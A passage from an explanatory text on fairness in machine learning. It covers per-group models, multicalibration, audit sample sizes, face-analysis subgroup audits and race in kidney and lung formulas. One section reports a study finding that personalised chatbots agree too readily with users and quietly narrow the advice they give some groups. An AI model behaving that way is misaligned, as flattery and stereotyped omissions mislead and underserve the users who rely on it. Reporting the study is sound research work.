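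Neither test requires the groups to have equal errors, so a set of models can pass while the gap widens, as long as no group is made worse off. This avoids levelling down, but a tiny gain for the worst-served group is enough to pass.

Ustun and colleagues built a method that uses these tests. It starts with a pooled model and repeatedly splits people by an attribute such as age or sex, giving each group its own model. It then discards any arrangement that fails a test on held-out data, so groups can share a model when splitting them would do harm. The table compares this method with fitting a separate logistic regression to every group. Gains are the increase in accuracy over a pooled model, in percentage points, for the group that gained most.

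| Prediction | Groups | Separate models: failed tests | Separate models: largest gain | Adaptive method: models used | Adaptive method: largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 1 | 17.6 | 9 | 10.0 |
| Sleep apnoea | 6 | 0 | 13.7 | 2 | 30.8 |
| Rearrest | 6 | 3 | 11.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Rearrest for violent crime | 6 | 0 | 13.6 | 6 | 14.4 |

The adaptive method failed no tests on any dataset. On rearrest, however, it gave up most of the largest gain to avoid harming anyone. The absence of failures is also limited evidence that the method is harmless, because a model fails only when the evidence of harm is statistically significant, and small groups rarely have enough data to show that.

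### When adding the group does harm

Adding attributes such as age, sex or race to a medical model can make it perform worse for some groups, although developers often assume that more information can only help. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) tested this on six clinical datasets in *When Personalization Harms Performance*. They used logistic regression with each attribute as a separate input, the standard approach. On four of the six datasets, at least one group had a significantly higher error rate than it would have had with a group-blind model or with another group's predictions. For ranking patients by risk and for calibration, at least one group was similarly worse off on five of the six.

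Their example of screening for sleep apnoea shows how an overall gain can hide the harm. These are error rates on the training data:

| Group | Patients | Without age and sex | With age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
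| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

The increases amount to only one or two young men and about three older women. Suriyakumar and colleagues report the same effects on test data.

One cause is a model too simple for the way the attributes combine. Suppose all young men and old women have a disease, and no young women or old men do. A model that adds one amount for being young and another for being female cannot represent this pattern. In a stylised dataset of 101 people, the best group-blind model predicts no disease for everyone and makes 50 errors. The best additive model using age and sex makes only 24 errors, but it misclassifies all 24 young women, whom the group-blind model classified correctly.

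Another cause is choosing between candidate models by overall accuracy, which can favour a model that helps one group but harms another. Fitting a separate model to each group avoids both problems but brings back the shortage of data. In the sleep apnoea data, separate models lowered the overall test error from 33.2% to 26.2% but raised one group's error by 7.8 percentage points.

No technique was safe in every case, and the best choice could differ between groups in the same hospital data. In a model that predicts deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race lowered the overall error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. Men whose race was recorded as "other" would have had an error 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race, so the model also failed the second test. Black women had an error of 55.5% even with sex and race included, but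 a separate model gave them an error about 33 points lower than the group-blind model did. For White men, a separate model was worse than the shared one.

Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore suggest giving each group whichever model serves it best: a shared model that ignores group membership, a shared model that uses it as an input, or a separate model trained only on that group. The developer should confirm the choice on new patients, because the best of three noisy results tends to overstate how well the model performs.

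Another option is to let people decide which attributes to report, which is a matter of consent as well as accuracy. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) tested systems that ask for an attribute only when it is expected to help. These systems increased the gains for every reporting group on five of six datasets. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having several models to choose from. In one comparison, just letting people opt out of harmful predictions reduced the error from 29.1% to 28.9%.

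### Gains that nobody can verify

The tests become harder to apply as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups. A dataset of 10,000 patients has about ten per group on average, so one more error raises a typical group's error rate by about 10 percentage points.

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, derive a lower bound on the error rate of any test of this kind, based on the group sizes, the number of attributes and the size of the gain. For some real datasets the bound is so high that no such test could reliably show that every group benefits. Developers then cannot rule out harm either, which is a reason to use fewer attributes or coarser groups, particularly when an attribute is sensitive or expensive to measure.

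They also prove that adding an attribute can make a model's explanations less useful for some groups even when every prediction, and therefore the model's accuracy, stays the same. For example, if a chest X-ray is enough to tell whether a patient has pneumonia, adding a blood count may lead the explanation to attribute the prediction to both, making it less clear to a doctor which one mattered.

### Adapting a large model to a language or clinic

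Training a large model from scratch for every group would be too expensive, so developers usually adapt a shared model. They can fine-tune all its parameters on local data, or keep them fixed and train a small add-on module.

A common kind of module is the low-rank adapter. For example, one layer of the model might store its parameters in a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, about 16.8 million numbers. The developer freezes this grid, trains two thin ones, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together, the thin grids contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original grid. A hospital group could keep one shared model and store a small module for each clinic.

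This resembles partial pooling. The shared parameters are learned from everyone's data, and the small size of the module limits how far the model for a clinic with few records can depart from them. But the limit does not loosen automatically as a clinic collects more records, so the developer has to choose the size of the module and how long to train it.

Local data can help a great deal, as it did for the fine-tuned speech recognisers and dermatology models in earlier sections. The two tests apply here too. A clinic's module should do at least as well on that clinic's patients as both the shared model alone and other clinics' modules. If another clinic's module does better, the local one was probably trained on too little data.

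A regional model takes this further by specialising in the languages of one part of the world. In the 2026 test of African speech recognition described earlier, the regional model Sahara-v2 barely beat the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash in Swahili but beat it by a wide margin in Igbo. So regional models seem most useful where general models are still weak, though Sahara-v2's maker ran that test.

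For written text, a regional model can have a tokeniser built for its languages, though this advantage has shrunk for languages such as Hindi, which the best general tokenisers now encode in fairly few tokens. A regional model may also be weaker at tasks that have little to do with the region, such as programming, if it is built on a smaller general model. A buyer therefore has to compare regional and general models on the work the model will do.

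### When people disagree about the right answer

The cases so far have had a correct answer, at least in principle, but whether a joke is offensive may depend on who is reading it. Developers usually ask several annotators to label each text, then train the model on the majority's label. If seven of ten annotators find a comment harmless, the model learns to treat it as harmless, even if the other three all belong to the group the comment is about. Likewise, a chatbot trained on people's pooled preferences between answers can learn to favor what the majority likes.

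One alternative is to predict each annotator's own label, using traits such as age, education and political views. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) tests this on two collections of online comments. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of harmful comments a model finds with the share of the comments it flags that are harmful.

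| Model | Hate speech | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on the majority's labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Text only, with a separate output for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and traits | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Text and traits, trained to place annotators who agree close together | 0.725 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that combinations of traits contribute substantially, whereas a 2023 study that used one trait at a time found no benefit. But their comparison does not isolate the value of the traits. The model in the second row needs a separate output for each of more than 2,000 annotators, many of whom supplied only about 20 labels, so it has the same shortage of data as any set of separate models. In the hate speech data, almost all the annotators appear in both the training and test sets, so the model can partly use a detailed combination of traits to recognise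 an individual rather than to learn what people of a certain background think.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found much smaller benefits for individuals. They gave language models annotators' traits and had the models judge offensiveness in three datasets. For prompted models that reasoned about the traits, accuracy on individual annotators was 58.8%, compared with 58.7% without the traits. For models with additional training, adding the traits lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 56.5%.

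The benefit was clearer when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text. Across the whole population of annotators, the accuracy of the prompted models rose from 67.3% to 69.0%, and the squared error of the trained models fell from 0.120 to 0.075. Wang and colleagues explain this by splitting each judgement into the general view of the text, a shift associated with the person's traits, and a personal remainder. Averaging over *n* people divides the variance of the remainder by *n* but leaves the systematic part intact, so improvements in predicting that part become visible. Some of the gain may arise more simply, because a model given only the text tends to produce the same answer for every annotator, whereas varied profiles produce varied answers, and their average can come closer to a divided public opinion.

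No single annotator trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. A model that relies on a trait to predict someone's opinion would therefore be stereotyping and would often be wrong.

The problem is worse for small groups. One of the three datasets has an average of 8.7 annotators per text, so a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators supplies less than one label for a typical text. The group's supposed view of that text may be based on one person's label or none at all. Asking people directly can be more informative. Zhang and Çöltekin cite earlier work in which a model given a few of a person's own labels on controversial texts outperformed one trained for everyone.

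### Chatbots that know who is asking

Chatbots increasingly keep profiles of their users and memories of past conversations. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how this information changes the answers of 13 language models. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, gender, education, economic status and health.

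Profiles and memories worsened the models' scores by an average of 45.9% for bringing up irrelevant personal details, 41.7% for narrowing the range of options and 61.7% for agreeing too readily with the user. Profiles also reduced accuracy on general reasoning questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking.

Stereotypes can do harm without anyone noticing when they narrow the advice a model gives. To measure this narrowing, the researchers combined 50 imaginary users with 100 requests for advice and generated each answer 20 times. They checked which useful options were missing and whether the omissions were associated with a particular user trait. For example, if a model tends to leave a useful investment out of its advice to poorer users, no single answer looks wrong, and users who never see the option cannot complain about it.

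The test may overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers added past conversations designed to prompt the models to use personal information. But a developer can run the first of the two tests on a chatbot by having it answer the same requests with and without the profile, then comparing the results for each group of users.

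## Many overlapping groups

All the methods described so far for comparing groups or correcting differences between them require a list of groups. Evaluators usually choose a few broad ones, such as men and women or a handful of races. A model can perform equally well on each of these groups and still perform poorly for people in particular combinations of them.

### Equal by sex and equal by race

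Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 patients, 250 in each combination of sex and race, with the following accuracy:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 62% | 98% | 80% |
| White | 98% | 62% | 80% |
| Both races | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A model can be wrong about 38% of Black women and White men and only 2% of everyone else, yet show no gap when its errors are compared by sex alone or by race alone. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) named this problem after the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour one party, though the problem can also arise by accident. They found similar failures when they applied standard methods to real data.

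The high error rates for Black women in face recognition were partly visible in the separate figures for women and for Black people, but other disparities are harder to see in figures for single attributes. In a study of government data, *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026) found little sign of bias against African people when it looked at one attribute at a time, but African people had the highest average error of any group when it combined attributes.

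Checking all four combinations would expose the failure in the table, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. For each yes-or-no attribute, a group can include only "yes", only "no", or both. Ten attributes therefore define 3^10 groups, or about 59,000, and 18 define about 387 million.

No imperfect model can do well on every possible group, because one such group is exactly the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups, such as women over 60 who live in the countryside, that a fairly simple rule can pick out from people's attributes.

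### Why the search is hard

Suppose an auditor marks each person in the test data with a 1 if the model was wrong about them and a 0 if it was right. Finding a badly served group then means finding a simple rule that predicts the 1s, which is itself a machine learning problem. Kearns and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent for false positive rates and selection rates. The learning problem, called weak agnostic learning, is to find a rule that does slightly better than chance when no available rule is perfect. It is computationally hard in the worst case, even for rules that only join conditions with "and", so an auditor can't expect any program to always find the worst group in a reasonable time.

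Real data is often easier to audit than the worst case, and an auditor can search for badly served groups with ordinary learning methods such as regression. Kearns and colleagues did this using community crime data with 18 protected attributes. One program produced a classifier, another searched for the group with the most unequal false positive rate, and the first then adjusted the classifier. The resulting classifiers had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large collection of groups and still made useful predictions. But such a search can miss a badly served group.

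### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, apply the same idea to predicted probabilities. They start from the problem that ordinary calibration can ignore differences within a group. If 60% of a group would repay a loan, a lender can predict a 60% chance of repayment for every member. These predictions are perfectly calibrated for the group, but they rate the most reliable borrowers no higher than the least reliable.

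Their remedy is multicalibration, which is calibration within every group of a large, possibly overlapping collection. For every group *S* in the collection and every predicted value *v*,

| average outcome among members of S who were given v − v | ≤ α

where α is the error that the developer will tolerate. (The definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group, because very few members may have received a particular value.) If the collection includes a group made up mostly of reliable borrowers, the lender can no longer give them the average for everyone. The groups need not be defined by race or sex at all.

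Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration and requires only that each group's average prediction be close to its average outcome. Suppose a model gives half of a group a 20% risk and the other half a 60% risk, but 40% of each half fall ill. The average prediction and the average outcome are both 40%, so the model is multiaccurate for this group. It is not multicalibrated, because its predictions are 20 points too low for the first half and 20 points too high for the second.

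Neither property requires equal error rates, which, as explained earlier, can differ between groups even when a model is calibrated within each of them.

### Correcting one group at a time

A developer can take any model that predicts probabilities and make it multicalibrated afterwards, using labelled data:

1. Round the predictions to a fixed set of values, such as multiples of 5%.
2. Find a group and a predicted value for which the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than α.
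3. Shift the predictions for those people to match their average outcome.
4. Repeat until no such group and value remain.

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes how to use the result on new people. The program saves each correction as a rule, then applies the rules to each new person in the order the corrections were made.

Suppose a model gives a 20% risk of a disease to 500 women over 65, out of 10,000 patients, and 175 of the 500 have the disease. The average outcome is 35%, so the correction raises their prediction from 20% to 35%. The average squared error for these women was

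0.35 × (1 − 0.20)² + 0.65 × (0 − 0.20)² = 0.250

and after the correction it is

0.35 × (1 − 0.35)² + 0.65 × (0 − 0.35)² = 0.2275

The reduction, 0.0225, is the square of the 15-point shift. Since these women are 5% of the patients, the average squared error for all patients falls by 0.05 × 0.0225, or about 0.0011.

Correcting one group's predictions can upset another group's calibration. Some of the women may also belong to a group of diabetic patients whose predictions were right before the shift. The program then has to correct that group too. The corrections must eventually stop, because each one lowers the overall squared error, which cannot fall below zero. If each correction affects at least 1% of people and shifts their predictions by at least 5 percentage points, it lowers the error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. Starting from an error of 0.2, the program can make at most 8,000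 corrections, and it usually makes far fewer.

The same argument explains why multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the corrected model's squared error is no higher than the original's. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the corrected model is more complex, since it includes all the corrections. The argument also assumes enough data. If only 20 people share a group and a predicted value, their average outcome may be high or low by chance, and a "correction" based on it can make predictions worse for new patients.

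### Do ordinary models need it?

Step 2 is a search for a badly calibrated group, so in the worst case it is as hard as the search described earlier. In experiments, it matters more whether the search finds anything worth correcting. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset, such as Black women and older people. Data used for corrections is not available for training, so they compared the corrected models with models that could train on all the data.

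On the tabular data, multicalibration algorithms did not improve calibration for the worst-calibrated group when the model was a simple neural network. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated within groups too. The algorithms could help poorly calibrated models and large image and language models. Even then, ordinary recalibration, which applies a single adjustment to everyone's scores, sometimes did nearly as well. It was also much easier to use than the multicalibration algorithms, which needed careful tuning.

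A likely reason is that ordinary training already corrects many of the errors specific to particular groups. If a model's predictions are too low for older women, raising them lowers its average loss, so training tends to raise them if the model is flexible enough to fit that group separately.

A newer method has produced better results. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) trained a series of decision trees to correct a model's predictions, with each round using the previous round's predictions as an input. The developer lists attributes such as age and country, and the trees find the groups. The researchers tested the method on 11 datasets, using it to correct the predictions of a logistic regression. The table shows the average reduction in multicalibration error, which is based on the group with the strongest statistical evidence of bad calibration.

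| Method | Many automatically generated groups | Fewer than 15 chosen groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| A rival method based on decision trees | 12% | 51% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Ordinary recalibration | 10% | 16% |

The first column favours MCGrad, because the other two multicalibration methods protect only the groups a user lists. The results are also compatible with Hansen and colleagues' findings, since a logistic regression is too simple to learn many differences between groups by itself.

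Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, also report results for 147 of the company's own models. In live tests, MCGrad did significantly better than ordinary recalibration on 24 of the 27 models that already had it. Among the other 120, MCGrad improved one standard measure of prediction error for 89%. These results are good evidence that the method improves models in everyday use, but they don't show which groups benefited because they measure performance across all users.

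Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, prove that this kind of method can achieve multicalibration if its trees, or the models used in their place, can represent the necessary corrections. The method does not necessarily need less data than older ones. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon report that halving the calibration error takes about 16 times as much data with standard correction algorithms and about 8 times as much with the best possible method.

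### How many people an audit needs

Small groups are hard to measure as well as to correct. If *n* people from a group have reliable labels and the model's true error rate for the group is *p*, the 95% margin of error on the measured rate is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a true error rate of 5%, this gives:

| Labelled people in the group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points |
| 400 | 2.1 points |
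| 1,825 | 1.0 point |
| 7,300 | 0.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. An audit of two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands has 40 combinations. Measuring each to within one percentage point takes about 73,000 labelled people, even if the auditor recruits equal numbers for each. If the smallest combination is 0.5% of the population and the auditor samples at random, the audit needs 365,000.

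Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the model is equally accurate for all 40 combinations and the auditor tests each at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look different by chance. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to about 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of people needed per group from 1,825 to about 4,900.

An auditor can get more precise estimates for small groups by recruiting extra people from them or by partial pooling, but pooling can understate the unusual failures the auditor is looking for.

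This limit also applies to multicalibration. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon use a definition that weights each group's error by the group's size, so with a tolerance of 0.01, the predictions for a group that makes up 1% of the population could be wrong by any amount. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the tolerance within each group, which protects small groups better, but their guarantee covers only groups above a minimum size.

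### Hidden groups in face analysis

Some combinations that matter involve the photograph as well as the person. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested networks that classify faces as male or female. They divided three datasets by demographic attributes, conditions such as lighting and blur, and combinations of the two. The table gives the accuracy of one network, ResNet-50.

| Dataset | Everyone | Worst single condition | Worst combination |
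|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 92.8% | 83.4% (low image quality) | 71.7% |
| UTKFace | 92.3% | 86.6% (bright image) | 65.9% |
| CelebA | 98.9% | 89.3% (blurred) | 91.4% |

On the first two datasets, searching through combinations of conditions found much worse failures than looking at single conditions. On CelebA, it found nothing worse than blur alone, perhaps because the researchers left out combinations with too few images.

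The worst groups may be very small. Aslam and colleagues do not give their minimum size, but 29 correct answers out of 44 would produce the 65.9% figure. The margin of error would then be about 14 points. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a network with 92.3% accuracy would make three or four errors on 44 images, not 15. But the worst of many noisy results usually looks worse than it really is, so the true gap is probably smaller than 26 points.

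The researchers then tried several remedies, including reweighting and group DRO, and repeated the audit. No remedy worked best everywhere. On UTKFace, giving more weight to rare groups raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy to 74.2%. If the group that was originally worst had 44 images, a different group was now the worst, because no number of correct answers out of 44 gives 74.2%. An auditor who tracks only the worst score could therefore wrongly assume that the original group had improved by the same amount. The researchers also used a single random seed, so some differences between remedies may not recur with another seed.

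### When fairness measures disagree

The same experiment shows how a choice of measure can decide which model looks fairest. These are the results for ResNet-50 on UTKFace:

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 65.9% | 26.4 points |
| More weight for rare groups | 92.7% | 74.2% | 18.5 points |
| Group DRO | 89.4% | 72.7% | 16.7 points |

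Group DRO has the smallest gap, but the reweighted model is more accurate both overall and for the worst group. A certifier who ranked models by the gap would therefore choose group DRO, the less accurate model, as in the earlier examples of levelling down.

Measures can also differ in how they combine many groups into one score. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond base metric* that evaluators often overlook this step. Suppose one model has errors of 5%, 5%, 5% and 15% in four groups, and another has errors of 4%, 12%, 4% and 12%. The first model has the larger maximum gap (10 points against 8) but the smaller average gap between pairs of groups (5.0 points against 5.3). The maximum gives priority to the group furthest behind, while the average also reflects how many groups are behind. Monnier and colleagues argue that evaluators should justify this choice openly, because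 it depends on what they mean by fairness.

This is a practical problem for organisations that certify face recognition. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 asks for differences and ratios in error rates between groups but, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), does not prescribe a single fairness score. The testing company Fime compared 19 measures and concluded in its summary, *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, that the right one depends on the type of bias. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) likewise reports that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

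Some measures are poor choices. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) shares Grother and colleagues' objection to setting a separate threshold for each group before comparing results.

The evidence on how often measures disagree is weaker. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports high disagreement on an index designed to measure it, but the study grouped people by the first letter of their names. In the paper's example, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all put the four groups in the same order from best to worst. The index may be high partly because it ranks groups by the size of each number, even though high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad.

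The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies identity checks, added an optional test for demographic differences in its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024). Its *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* describes a certification that uses at least 10,000 tests to assess performance by skin tone, age and gender. That is plenty for a few broad groups, but spreading 10,000 tests evenly over six skin types, three age bands and two genders would leave about 280 per combination, giving a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points on a 5% error rate.

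### Who chooses the groups

Since no audit can measure every group well, somebody has to decide which ones matter. Hansen and colleagues chose attributes they thought practitioners would consider sensitive. Tax and colleagues report that developers often struggle to make such a list, and that changes in law or policy can make it outdated. Using an algorithm to find the groups makes this easier, but someone still has to choose which attributes it searches. The algorithm cannot find a group defined by information that nobody recorded, such as caste in most Indian datasets.

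The choice of categories matters as much as the choice of attributes. Suppose an audit puts three populations into one category, "Asian":

| Population | Share of the category | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 4% |
| Second | 30% | 6% |
| Third | 10% | 24% |
| Whole category | 100% | 6.6% |

If the error rate for everyone is 6%, the category's error rate looks acceptable, even though the model is wrong about almost a quarter of the third population. Multicalibration for "Asian" people would not protect that population either, unless the collection included another group that identified its members more specifically. A short list of categories also fits people of mixed ancestry poorly, and they may be placed in "other" with people who have little in common with them.

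Finer categories would reveal the third population's problem but leave fewer people in each. An audit with 2,000 people in the whole category would have about 200 from this population. With an error rate of 24%, the margin of error would be about 6 points, which is too wide to track small improvements but narrow enough to show that something is badly wrong. An auditor can therefore look for large failures in groups much too small for a precise comparison.

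Auditors of face analysis often do not know people's race or sex, so they use software to guess. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reliability of these guesses affects the audit. Suppose the true error rates in two equally large groups are 5% and 15%, and the software puts a random 20% of each group in the other. The auditor would measure 7% and 13%, so a gap of 10 points would look like a gap of 6. More photographs would make these figures more precise, but the measured gap would still be 4 points too small.

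## Should a model be told a person's group?

A clinic that tests a model separately on women and men has to record each patient's sex, but it does not have to give that information to the model. Most of the methods described so far need group data, at least to test whether they worked. The main dispute is whether a model should use a person's race, sex or age to make predictions.

### Four premises

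The case for a group-aware model has four premises:

1. The relation between the inputs and the outcome differs between groups.
2. The other available inputs do not capture the difference.
3. Someone can record group membership accurately and fairly.
4. Using it leaves each group better off.

If all four premises are true, a group-blind model makes avoidable errors without clearly protecting anyone, but each premise can be false.

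An apparent difference between groups may come from the records rather than the people, as in the earlier hiring example, where raters marked women down. Defenders of group-aware models can reply that this is a reason to check the labels, and that some outcomes, such as deaths, are hard to mislabel.

Critics of race in medical formulas mostly argue that it stands in for something else, such as income, diet or exposure to pollution, and that a model could use that instead. The usual reply is that nobody knows what that something is, or that the records don't include it. As Ceccon and colleagues point out, leaving race out is also ineffective when the other inputs reveal it, though in that case a flexible model may not need race as a separate input.

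Recording race is harder than recording age. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, a study of lung tests at a US safety-net hospital system, patients reported their own race or a technician inferred it. The category "Black" included both recent immigrants from Africa and the Caribbean and people whose ancestors had lived in the United States for generations. A rough category can still improve predictions on average, but only where people use it much as they did in the training data.

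The fourth premise often fails in practice, as the tests of benefit to each group showed. A developer can use the group-blind model for any group that the extra input harms. But that does not help when a formula influences who gets a donated kidney, because moving one patient up the waiting list moves another down.

Several widely used medical formulas have recently dropped race, so researchers can check the premises against real patients. These formulas are much simpler than a neural network, but the same question applies to them.

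### Kidney function

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from blood creatinine, age and sex. The standard US equation of 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same filtration rate.

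The multiplier could affect a patient's treatment. US patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their rate falls to about 20. If a White patient's estimate was 18, a Black patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level got an estimate of 21 and could not yet start accumulating time.

In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) fitted new equations without using data on race. They compared estimates from the old and new equations with directly measured filtration rates in 4,050 other people. The table gives the median error of the estimates, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

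| Equation using creatinine | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation's error for Black people is about as large as the old one's but in the opposite direction, and the difference in error between the groups has grown from 3.2 to 7.5. This is aggregation bias, as in the two-slope example. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, which defends the old equation, objects that the same estimate now corresponds to different true rates in Black and other patients.

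Supporters of the change can answer that the direction of the error matters. An estimate that is too high delays diagnosis and referral for a transplant. But one that is too low can also harm patients, by worrying them unnecessarily or leading to a smaller dose of a drug than they need.

According to *Updated US Prevalence Estimates for Chronic Kidney Disease Stage and Complications*, the change moved more than 5 million US adults to a different stage of kidney function. The share with a filtration rate below 60, a usual threshold for chronic kidney disease, rose from 7.1% to 9.9% among Black people and fell from 7.5% to 5.9% among others. In the US military health system, *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* found that 3,008 Black adults and 12,147 others changed category, which was 46% and 44%, respectively, of the adults in each group whom at least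 one of the two equations placed below 60.

In 2022 the US transplant network required race-neutral estimates of kidney function, and it later told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Of these, 109 gained an average of 2.7 years of waiting time. Another 104 gained none because they lacked the necessary laboratory records.

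A better measurement may make the choice between these equations unnecessary. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for a replacement for race in a study of 1,248 people with kidney disease. For Black participants, 42% of creatinine-based estimates came within 10% of the measured rate when the equation included race, and 31% when it did not. Adding body composition and other influences on creatinine did not make up the loss. When the equation used cystatin C, a different substance in the blood, 41% of estimates came within 10% without including race.

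The second premise was therefore true of the inputs most laboratories had, but false once they measured cystatin C. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of English patients, also found that the race-free creatinine equations were less accurate for Black than for White people, but found no such difference for any equation that included cystatin C. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* describes the cystatin C test as relatively expensive and not widely available, which limits its use in practice.

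The old multiplier also worked poorly outside the United States. The Black participants whose data produced the US equations were African Americans, as *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes, whereas a European group recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. In the English study, removing the multiplier did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients. In *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required*, which tested 100 Brazilians, the creatinine estimates were if anything slightly better without it. The third premise may hold in the country that supplied the data and fail elsewhere, even when the group label is the same.

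### Lung function

To test someone's lungs, a technician measures how much air the person can blow out and compares it with a reference value for healthy people of the same age, height and sex. The international reference equations of 2012 also included race. They gave lower reference values for Black people than for White people, so a Black patient could blow out less air than a similar White patient and still get a normal result.

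In 2023 the American Thoracic Society advised against race-specific reference equations for lung function tests. Its recommended replacement is a weighted average of the old race-specific equations, so, as *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out, "race neutral" means only that doctors don't use race to choose the equation. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the switch moved 22.8% of Black patients to a more severe category and 19.3% of White patients to a less severe one, and almost no one in either group moved in the opposite direction.

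Diao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, estimated the effects for the whole United States. The new reference could change whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing. One type of impairment would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among White people. Because lung tests also decide eligibility for jobs and benefits, a worse result can help or harm the same person:

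- Disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion a year for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans.
- About 2.3 million people could gain or lose eligibility for certain occupations, such as firefighting.
- A patient with a worse result may get treatment sooner, but a surgeon may also consider the same patient too ill for an operation.

The new categories are more accurate if they better match what happens to patients later. Diao and colleagues found that the old and new references were about equally good at identifying which people would develop symptoms, need care or die, so taking account of race had not clearly improved prediction. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients at one hospital. Black patients whose result changed from normal to abnormal under the new reference later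 resembled those with abnormal results under both. White patients whose result changed from abnormal to normal later resembled those with normal results under both.

This evidence counts against the first premise. Average lung size differed between the groups, but if small lungs carry much the same risk for everyone, a lower standard for Black patients hides disease. The smaller average may also have a harmful cause, such as polluted air, and a reference that treats it as normal would then classify the effects of that harm as healthy.

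### Heart risk

The 2013 US equations for estimating the risk of heart disease and stroke had separate versions for Black and White people. Their successor, PREVENT, does not use race. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Khan, Matsushita and colleagues, 2023) fitted and tested it on 6.6 million adults. PREVENT adds kidney function to the usual inputs, such as blood pressure and cholesterol. Doctors can also enter a social deprivation index, which summarises conditions such as poverty, education and housing in the patient's postal area.

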